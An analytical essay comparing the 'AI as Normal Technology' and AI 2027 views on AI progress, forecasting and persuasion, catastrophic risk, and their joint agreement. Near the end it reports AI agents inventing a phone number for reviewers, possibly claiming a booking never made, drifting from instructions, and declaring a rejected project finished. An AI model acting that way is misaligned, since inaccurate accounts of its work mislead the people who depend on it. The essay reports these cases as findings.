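
The two statements are compatible. Suppose someone gives their own view a 10% chance of being wrong today and a 30% chance if AI began to improve itself. These numbers are invented, since Narayanan and Kapoor give none, but a person who held them would still expect to be right after self-improvement arrived. In that sense self-improvement isn't a crux, but it is relevant evidence, so Narayanan and Kapoor can't treat Alexander's arguments about it as beside the point. Their work on the study of AI agents shows that they were no longer doing so by 2026.

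The footnote also doesn't say what would count as achieving RSI. Cunningham and colleagues note that some people use the term for any technology that contributes to its own improvement. AI has done that for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that AI development already relies heavily on AI. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, which has not happened.

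Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends much more on their claim that nobody can build strong AGI without a long period of real-world feedback. In Asterisk they accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. Evidence against them would come earlier if a company trained a model almost entirely on its own computers and the model then learned unfamiliar jobs in other organisations as quickly as a new employee. That would undermine their first premise even if human researchers had designed the model. If instead AI took over all of AI research but its successors still needed years of practice in each industry, that would count against Alexander's view.

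A reader of the joint essay proposed a smaller test by asking whether Narayanan and Kapoor think it extremely unlikely that AI will learn to handle complicated travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000.

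## Are humans already near the limit in forecasting and persuasion?

Self-improvement would add little to AI's power in skills where people are already about as good as anyone could be. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay names two such skills, forecasting and persuasion. It predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

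### Why there might be a limit

A forecast can be wrong because the forecaster lacked skill or information, or because chance decided the outcome. No forecaster can remove the error that comes from chance, which is called irreducible error. For example, weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

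A common way to grade forecasts, the Brier score, separates the two kinds of error. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Some forecasting error is irreducible. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and one who says 60% averages 0.22, so even a far more intelligent forecaster could improve on the second by only 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best human teams are about this close to the limit in geopolitics. Chess has no element of chance, so a player can keep getting better results by calculating better. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks leave AI as much room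 to outperform humans as chess does.

### Has anyone reached it?

Alexander agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. In the AI Futures Project's reply, he compares placing it there to concluding that the speed of light is 25 miles per hour because the fastest human runs at that speed. Evolution put no particular pressure on people to win forecasting contests, and the best forecaster in a village will usually lose to the best in a large city.

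Forecasting methods have improved too. Alexander suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters by 2010, and at teams of superforecasters by 2020. Superforecasters are the small group with exceptional forecasting records whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified. On persuasion, Alexander asks whether someone who had only seen their own village could have predicted anyone as persuasive as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

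This history shows that every earlier record was below the limit, but not how far below it the current record is. Records can keep being broken by smaller and smaller margins. Alexander partly accepts this. He says Narayanan and Kapoor "have chosen their example well", that forecasting may not have much room left to improve, and that it is more plausibly near a theoretical maximum than, for example, energy generation.

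Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025, before the 2026 test results described below. They objected that Alexander had read their claim as one about biology, and asked whether he thought they believed a time traveller from the savanna could predict elections. In their view, people owe their abilities to their tools, including AI. They also argued that irreducible error isn't fixed, because better polling makes elections easier to predict. Better AI will therefore often improve both sides of the comparison. They hypothesise that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from huge amounts of computation, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can reach almost all the achievable accuracy.

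Part of this reply clarifies the prediction. The original wording already allowed for teams and simple tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor didn't add them to escape an objection. The claim about computation can also be tested. If it is true, extra computing power should stop improving an AI's forecasts once they are as good as a good team's.

But counting AI among the human tools makes the prediction much harder to refute. A team that can consult the best forecasting AI can match it by copying its answers, even if the team's members contribute nothing. To keep the prediction testable, one must either limit the humans to simple tools, as the original essay did, or ask whether a team with AI forecasts better than the AI alone. This is already a practical problem, since top forecasters now use AI to find information and check their analysis.

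### The contests between forecasters

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a forecasting website, and hundreds of entrants had answered questions such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang had built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Humans had taken the top two places in the spring, and in July Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning.

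But the Cup is a poor test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. It has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and the human entrants compete individually and aren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. Cassi AI's system also became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to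 estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the objection is good, since its forecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and the prediction was about teams in particular.

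Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In a forum post, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had clearly beaten those prices, after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If both sets of forecasts are near the market price, their similar scores are weak evidence of how well either would do without it.

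The best available test is a contest Metaculus runs between ten professional forecasters and the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. Metaculus combines each group's answers into a team forecast. As Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, explains for the spring round, the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

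100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 41% instead of 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these average scores:

| Round | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
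| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the last round was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. The result also depends on which bots are on the team, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

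So the prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting has not failed, because in this contest AI has only caught up with them. In November 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. There was much better evidence for "equal" than for "beat".

But AI caught up with the professionals quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning implies that it should now stop gaining on them. If the professionals are close to the limit, the bots' score should stay near zero as AI models improve, whereas it should become clearly positive if Alexander is right. Two rounds near zero fit both views, because a rising score would also pass through zero.

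Some evidence already counts against the claim about computation. In the spring round, Metaculus ran eight AI models at both ordinary and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. Those bots were weaker than the professionals, so this doesn't show that extra reasoning still helps at the professionals' level. Telling the Future argues that AI's main advantage is that it can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI doesn't have to. This closely resembles the speed advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor thought was unique to games like chess.

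Some forecasting errors also look reducible. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Chance should produce errors in both directions, so a repeated error in one direction suggests that a better method could remove some of it. Some experts reply that this may be one large mistake repeated across many related questions. The evidence is also about AI progress, while AI as Normal Technology's prediction was about geopolitics.

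Nobody has yet tested AI well on forecasts over many years. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Persuasion has had a more decisive test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it in a text chat with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

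The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. This is how far each group moved people's ratings, compared with the control group:

| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
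| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

None of the individual debaters or members of the public had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

The coaching is a partial test of Narayanan and Kapoor's point that better AI also improves people. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could open any of their old chats and see what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they used more facts and wrote longer messages, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance, and AI stayed about four points ahead. But the debaters still worked alone and without tools during the chats. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, and the debaters couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A team with prepared answers might have done better.

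AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from writing more, and faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. The AI's win without those limits suggests that even champion debaters were well short of the limit of persuasion in text chats.

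When the researchers surveyed people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

### Is a donation against one's interest?

The fourth experiment came closer to testing whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interest, because it measured what they did with real money rather than their views on a policy. People received a £1 bonus and, after chatting with an AI or a human canvasser, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. The AI's effect was therefore more than three times as large, though this ratio compares the increases in donations, not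 the totals.

Having less money afterwards is a weak reason to say a donation was against the donor's interest. People give to charity because they care about what it does, and someone who thinks the money was well spent has got something they wanted. They also had at most £1 to lose. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they donated. The AI had not made them lasting donors, but there was also no clear sign that they felt tricked and gave less.

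The experiments therefore undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for their prediction, that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion, though they don't refute the prediction as worded. It would be odd if AI were much better than experts at getting people to give money to a charity but no better at getting them to give it to a swindler. People may be more suspicious when they have more to lose, but participants in these experiments were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

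Researchers could test persuasion directly by paying people for correct answers while paid experts and an AI each try to talk them into wrong ones. They could then compare how much money each persuader cost the participants.

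## Did each side demand evidence that it did not supply itself?

Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are specific enough that an experiment could prove them wrong. Alexander complains that much of the rest of their case is too vague to test this way. He also says they hold warnings about AI catastrophe to a standard that their own warnings would fail. AI 2027 faces a similar charge, because it puts dates on events that nobody has a tested method of predicting.

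### Probabilities of catastrophe and the loss of social trust

In July 2024, before either text appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting how often similar events (a "reference class") have happened, as a car insurer does, or by calculating from a reliable model, as a poker player does. Human extinction from AI has neither, so estimates rest on personal judgement and vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

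A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster estimates the probabilities of rare events accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred. On the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, their averages differ by roughly 0.01², or one ten-thousandth, and luck makes individual scores vary far more than that. Telling the two apart would take about 1/0.01⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million.

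A product manager at Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but object that a forecaster's record on AI progress reveals almost nothing about extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, for example that worried people are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a double standard, but they state it openly and give a political reason for it. It makes sense when a government is deciding whether to ban something, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how large the risk is.

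In the AI Futures Project's reply, Alexander argues that *AI as Normal Technology* drops its standard of evidence when it discusses other dangers. He says the paper treats the erosion of social trust as a real risk, although nobody has a precise model of it. He finds it extremely plausible that AI will damage trust, but says people are far from sure that AI won't improve it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial defence. Their standard applied to numerical probabilities, and they never gave one for lost trust. They also have a rough reference class in the Industrial Revolution, which brought exploitation and inequality. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that their argument doesn't extend to laws against the harms of present AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

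But the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay also says that if AI is normal technology, these social risks are "far more important" than the catastrophic ones. Ranking them requires some idea of how likely a catastrophe is, and here the essay gets that idea by assuming, without argument, that AI is normal technology.

The inconsistency is worse when Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies. In 2024 they wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked how they could know this when they thought the risk so uncertain. People can sometimes know that an action raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, as with smoking in a fireworks factory. But AI as Normal Technology, published in 2025, says that even the direction of a policy's effects is very uncertain, and then concludes that nonproliferation (limiting who can obtain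 powerful AI) makes AI risks worse in the long run.

AI as Normal Technology also says policymakers should prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Its recommendation to promote competition through open model releases does not meet that standard. The paper admits that this policy might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It advises caution and a readiness to change course, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

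### An asteroid and a nuclear war

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that its true probability is zero. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, in this category. Another example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its orbit already determined whether it would hit, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on how the future unfolds and observations made now are unlikely to settle it.

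Alexander calls the distinction incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. The middle half of Metaculus forecasts for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone with complete foreknowledge would give nuclear war a probability of 0% or 100%, and would do the same for AI catastrophe. Facts known only inside a government, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also greatly change the estimate for nuclear war.

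The disagreement among forecasters doesn't affect the definition, which depends on whether research could settle the question. It weakens the 2024 complaint that estimates of AI risk vary too much, but how much depends on which numbers one compares. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates spans a factor of 48, compared with a factor of 2.5 for nuclear war on Metaculus. But the experts' median of 3% was only about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, a smaller gap than between the two nuclear groups.

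Alexander's stronger point is that the two cases differ only in degree. Research might show that one kind of AI system never seeks power, but companies can build other kinds, and governments will decide how much control to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that human choices make radically different futures possible. If so, the risk of an AI catastrophe is at least partly like the risk of nuclear war. The distinction is coherent, but AI risk doesn't clearly belong in the same category as asteroid risk.

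A risk shouldn't be ignored just because it is speculative, and astronomers kept measuring the asteroid YR4 when an impact was uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend more research on AI risks, so Alexander overstates their position when he says they want to deprioritise all speculative risks. But the astronomers could expect to know years before 2032 whether YR4 would hit. Nobody knows whether researchers will learn enough about misalignment before a company builds a dangerous system, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that concrete evidence might come too late.

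### A median without a date

Alexander could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to say when AI might transform the world. They had compared themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could not have predicted electricity. He guessed from this that they meant a delay of 50 to 100 years, but didn't know whether they would also accept 25 or 200.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject dated scenarios as part of the other side's worldview. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they also describe their thesis as a causal framework and "as much a prescription as a prediction". A description of 2045 would have to predict choices that Narayanan and Kapoor are trying to influence.

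This explains why Narayanan and Kapoor don't write a story like AI 2027, but not why they give no probabilities. A forecaster who is unsure what people will choose can give a wide range. Their "median outcome" also makes sense only if there are outcomes on both sides of it. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong, but they don't say how likely that is, which policymakers would need to know.

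In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted a more modest kind of forecast when they wrote that predicting benchmark results or economic effects was "more achievable and meaningful" than predicting extinction. They could, for example, have forecast the share of American working hours that AI will assist in 2030, which would require neither a scenario nor agreement about superintelligence. Neither the original essay nor the September 2025 guide contains such a forecast.

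Narayanan and Kapoor want to measure the present better. They think much of the effort spent on prediction is misdirected, because the two sides can't agree on how fast AI is spreading now and they doubt that people would recognize AGI even after it had arrived. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system for agents that could transform particular kinds of work. Such a system would be valuable to both sides, but someone has to decide which abilities should trigger a warning, and that requires predicting what those abilities will lead to.

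When Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the thesis of AI as Normal Technology "almost tautological", they mean that it seems obvious to people who already share it, and they say the same of the superintelligence worldview. This doesn't concede that the thesis is impossible to refute, since a claim can seem obvious and still be false. The more serious problem is that they call it "a very weak claim". The claim is only that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, which can't by itself support conclusions as strong as theirs, such as that governments should reject nonproliferation.

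The exclusion of military AI is a more serious gap. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they leave it out because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. For civilian AI, they see no straightforward reason to expect countries to race each other into accidents. They compare it to nuclear power, which never had an arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons. Alexander replies that armed forces depend on civilian companies for the most advanced AI, so military competition will discourage governments from controlling those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice also isn't limited to civilian concerns, since their examples of nonproliferation include export controls on hardware, which governments defend largely on military grounds.

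### Kokotajlo's predictions from 2021

The summary of AI 2027 reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum lists "previous forecasting successes" among what informed the scenario. The best known is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on to 2026.

Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, his blog post announcing the scenario, that Kokotajlo "got it all right", with some exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions "eerily accurate" but the social ones wrong overall. The concession they recall from Kokotajlo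 was spoken, but Alexander's post does record one social error in writing. Kokotajlo later evaluated the essay himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Kokotajlo's record should count as some evidence even by Narayanan and Kapoor's standards. They wrote in 2024 that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of future skill at the same task, but that a good record on elections wouldn't make someone credible about an alien landing. His record therefore supports AI 2027's forecasts of AI capabilities more than its forecasts of how governments and the public will respond, and both endings depend on those responses. The record is also subject to a selection effect, since people discuss the 2021 essay mainly because so much of it came true.

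Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story, and his method made this very likely. Suppose each year's history had a 60% chance of being broadly right if the earlier ones were. The whole five-year story would then have a chance of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. (The 60% is invented.)

But in *What 2026 looks like*, he also demanded that anyone who counted the divergence against his judgement produce an equally detailed scenario of their own from 2021. That is unfair to critics who think social effects are too unpredictable for such scenarios, because they can't meet the demand without abandoning their position. The predicted wave of propaganda did not appear, which is some evidence for their position.

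The dates in AI 2027 also rest heavily on personal judgement, as did most of the parameters in its timelines model. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor described subjective probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers", which would fit many of those parameters. But a forecast of coding ability is easier to defend than a forecast of extinction, because new measurements can contradict it within months.

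### COVID-19 and Halley's Comet

Alexander's argument for taking speculative risks seriously relies on a column by the economist Tyler Cowen from 3 March 2020. Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" saw how fast it was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that the world usually changes slowly and that very bad scenarios were unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. Cowen noted that base-rate thinking often does better than expert opinion, but he leaned towards the growthers, who turned out to be right. Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor reason like the base-raters.

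He himself raises the objection that he picked a case in which the alarm was justified, when he could have picked the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. He answers that he is only asking people to judge uncertain dangers with the best tools they have, and not to treat great uncertainty as proof of safety. He doesn't claim that alarms usually turn out to be right.

This is a sound rule for making decisions, but it loses much of what made the analogy persuasive. Without a count of the false alarms, we can't use the pandemic to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. The growthers also had case counts, epidemic models and earlier pandemics to rely on, the kinds of evidence Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. Alexander replies that people at the time still insisted there was "no evidence" of a coming pandemic. That is a fair warning that people can apply a demand for evidence badly, but it doesn't show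 that the demand is wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor want society to become more resilient to many kinds of shocks, and they don't tell governments to assume that AI is safe. But they wrote in 2024 that policies should be helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible". Suppose a measure costs $10 billion, brings $4 billion in ordinary benefits, and makes a catastrophe less likely. Under their rule, governments would reject it whether the chance of catastrophe was one in a million or one in five. Alexander's complaint is justified for measures like this. The reader who questioned their 2024 essay made a similar point, asking whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high.

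### Should they have replied point by point?

Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer Alexander in detail because his cruxes differed from theirs. They preferred moderated conversations and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. In these, each side could ask the other basic questions, knowing that the recording would be edited before publication.

Their reason is sound for some of the dispute. For instance, once they had cleared up the misunderstanding about biology and forecasting, rebutting each of Alexander's examples would have added little.

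But the charges about social trust, nuclear war and military AI don't depend on Alexander's worldview. He applied Narayanan and Kapoor's own standards to their essay, and someone who expected AI to matter no more than spreadsheets could have raised the same objections. Narayanan and Kapoor's September guide doesn't address these charges. They could have answered three or four of the points in a page without committing to an endless exchange of rebuttals.

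### The same tests for both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor clearly state their main assumption, that established patterns of technology diffusion apply to AI unless specific evidence shows otherwise, but they don't say what evidence would be enough. The AI 2027 forecasters revealed far more of their reasoning by publishing their parameters and code, but at first they didn't make clear how much of it was guesswork. Unstated assumptions are common in arguments like theirs. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk and recommended paying less attention to the worst possible outcomes and more to how AI is embedded in society.

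AI 2027 does much better at making checkable predictions, with enough dated numbers for its authors to grade 15 of them for 2025 alone. Few of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are as easy to check. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are real tests, because a prediction that AI will never do something can be proved wrong even without a deadline. Their prediction that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI has neither a date nor an amount, so a small rise at any time would satisfy it.

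Neither side named many conditions that could soon prove it wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their thesis, and the clearest condition they have accepted, the arrival of strong AGI within a decade, could take until 2035 to settle. Events by the end of 2027 could refute the AI 2027 scenario, but not the broader view behind it. Lifland's range for the arrival of the automated coder is so wide that 2030, 2050 or 2080 would each fit his forecast.

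The AI 2027 forecasters have corrected more than Narayanan and Kapoor have, including a faulty formula, a misleading graph and their forecast dates. Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew their claim that only a cognitive bias made AI's arrival feel so fast, and said they should have been more explicit about self-improvement and about resilience to less extreme risks, but they kept their main thesis. Critics can find more errors in a model with published code than in an essay with few numbers, so the difference isn't simply a matter of honesty.

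## What did the two sides agree on in November 2025, and how has it held up?

The joint essay grew out of the CSET workshop of July 2025, where participants had failed to find firm disagreements about the near future. Carlini wrote a first draft from his conversations with both groups, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Alexander did not sign it, so it is not a withdrawal of any of the objections he had made four months earlier.

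### The two conditional agreements

The signatories agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They describe strong AGI as "humans in the cloud", meaning AI that learns, adapts, works on its own and coordinates with other AIs at least as well as top humans do, and is faster and cheaper. Until then, they expect people to move to other tasks when AI takes over their old ones. They also expect that automating part of AI research will speed it up, but not dramatically, because the remaining parts will limit progress. They think industries will hand over work slowly, as they come to trust AI and build what they need to use it.

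Both sides also agree that things would not be normal at all if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They think their framework might survive if strong AGI arrived by a slower route, though they consider the end of that route too distant to plan for.

The first statement was a concession by the AI 2027 side. Alexander had argued that AI was spreading unusually fast, but his three co-authors signed a text that calls its diffusion "fairly gradual". In AI 2027, algorithmic progress runs four times as fast once AI takes over coding, months before AI surpasses people at everything, and most readers would call that dramatic. A footnote addresses the conflict by saying that the three expect AI to stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. It doesn't specify how long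 before, so they could explain almost any early upheaval as a sign that strong AGI was near.

Narayanan and Kapoor became more specific. They had refused to describe 2035 or 2045, but in Asterisk they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Strong AGI could do virtually all of those jobs, so they are in effect predicting that it won't arrive before about 2075. They also accepted a condition under which they would be wrong, although they doubted that people would recognise AGI even after it had arrived.

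### Is the second agreement true by definition?

The signatories argue that strong AGI would, by definition, adapt as well as top humans, so it would also be better than people at moving to new tasks. Workers who lost one task to AI could then no longer count on finding another.

How much of the agreement is left depends on what "deployed" means. If it means that the whole economy uses strong AGI, the agreement is empty, because nobody would call that normal. But Narayanan and Kapoor use the word to mean only that a capability has been made available. In that sense, they have conceded a substantial point, that sufficiently capable AI would change the world quickly despite regulation, habit and outdated procedures. This isn't true by definition. Companies can already hire capable people in countries with lower wages, but many don't because of the law, the language or a lack of trust. Some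 of those reasons would also apply to AI that works like humans in the cloud.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the agreement without contradicting themselves because they think AI can become strong AGI only by learning from real-world use. Much of the slow diffusion would therefore have to happen before strong AGI exists. If a company built strong AGI in the lab within a few years, that premise would be wrong too.

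### The shared forecasts

The signatories made several predictions about the rest of the decade, some worded so cautiously that hardly any outcome could prove them wrong.

| Shared forecast | How firmly they put it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI saturates the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Possible | On course |
| AI still can't reliably do simple errands at the end of 2029 | Would not surprise them much | Too early to judge |
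| AI can't work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI | Expected | Strained |
| AI can't independently discover new science by early 2029 | Expected | Strained |
| Strong AGI doesn't arrive before 2029 | Probable | Too early to judge, but Kokotajlo no longer agrees |

The first forecast covers every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The signatories thought it might even hold for the ARC-AGI tests, puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI.

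People can solve all of ARC-AGI-3, the newest of these tests. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5%. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between models. By that figure, AI has not yet saturated the test, but the forecast has more than two years left.

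Both sides predicted that benchmarks would saturate, so saturation can't show which of them is right, and they differ over what it would mean. In April 2026, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, explained why high scores can mislead. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can check, and AI companies can train their models on that kind of task. Software maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench. The AI 2027 side accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness, but thinks it is smaller than the other side does.

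**Errands.** The signatories' example of a simple errand is booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Their point is that AI might sometimes fail in ways a person wouldn't, not that it will usually fail. A human travel agent might choose a flight the customer dislikes, but won't book one to London by accident. An AI might get lost on the website, book nothing, and then claim to have booked the flight. AI 2027 expects that developers will probably fix such flaws within ten years, and plausibly within five, while AI as Normal Technology expects it to take much longer.

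Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that web browsers with built-in AI agents have struggled to attract users, and that OpenAI's Instant Checkout had underwhelming results in a trial with Walmart. This is weak evidence about reliability, since shoppers may prefer the websites they know. Walmart had more success with an assistant in its own app, which about half of the app's users have tried.

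An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues shows the mistakes in more detail. They asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple breathing exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote the app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in 45 minutes for about $25. But it couldn't find login details that the researchers had given it, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. Apple approved the app, but after submitting it the agent checked for approval every five minutes for ten days, which accounted for most of the total cost of about $1,000.

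This task was harder than booking a flight, and the agent did it almost alone. But one success doesn't show how often the agent would fail, and the phone number it invented is the kind of mistake the signatories had in mind. Several of the same researchers had earlier found that agents' reliability was improving much more slowly than their average accuracy.

Within months, two projects cast doubt on the prediction that AI wouldn't be able to operate autonomously for long periods. In January 2026, Wilson Lin of the software company Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser. They ran for a week without interruption and wrote more than a million lines of code. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for public use. Carlini, who had drafted the joint essay, had Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The project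 cost about $20,000, and the compiler could compile Linux, a widely used operating system.

The two AI research projects that Kirgis and colleagues set up in 2026 show what is still missing. Over six days, the agents gradually stopped following their instructions. Both papers were over the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again.

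The signatories didn't say what counts as operating or as a long period. Their prediction was wrong if an AI only has to keep working for days, but it still holds if the AI has to finish a long project as well as a skilled person would.

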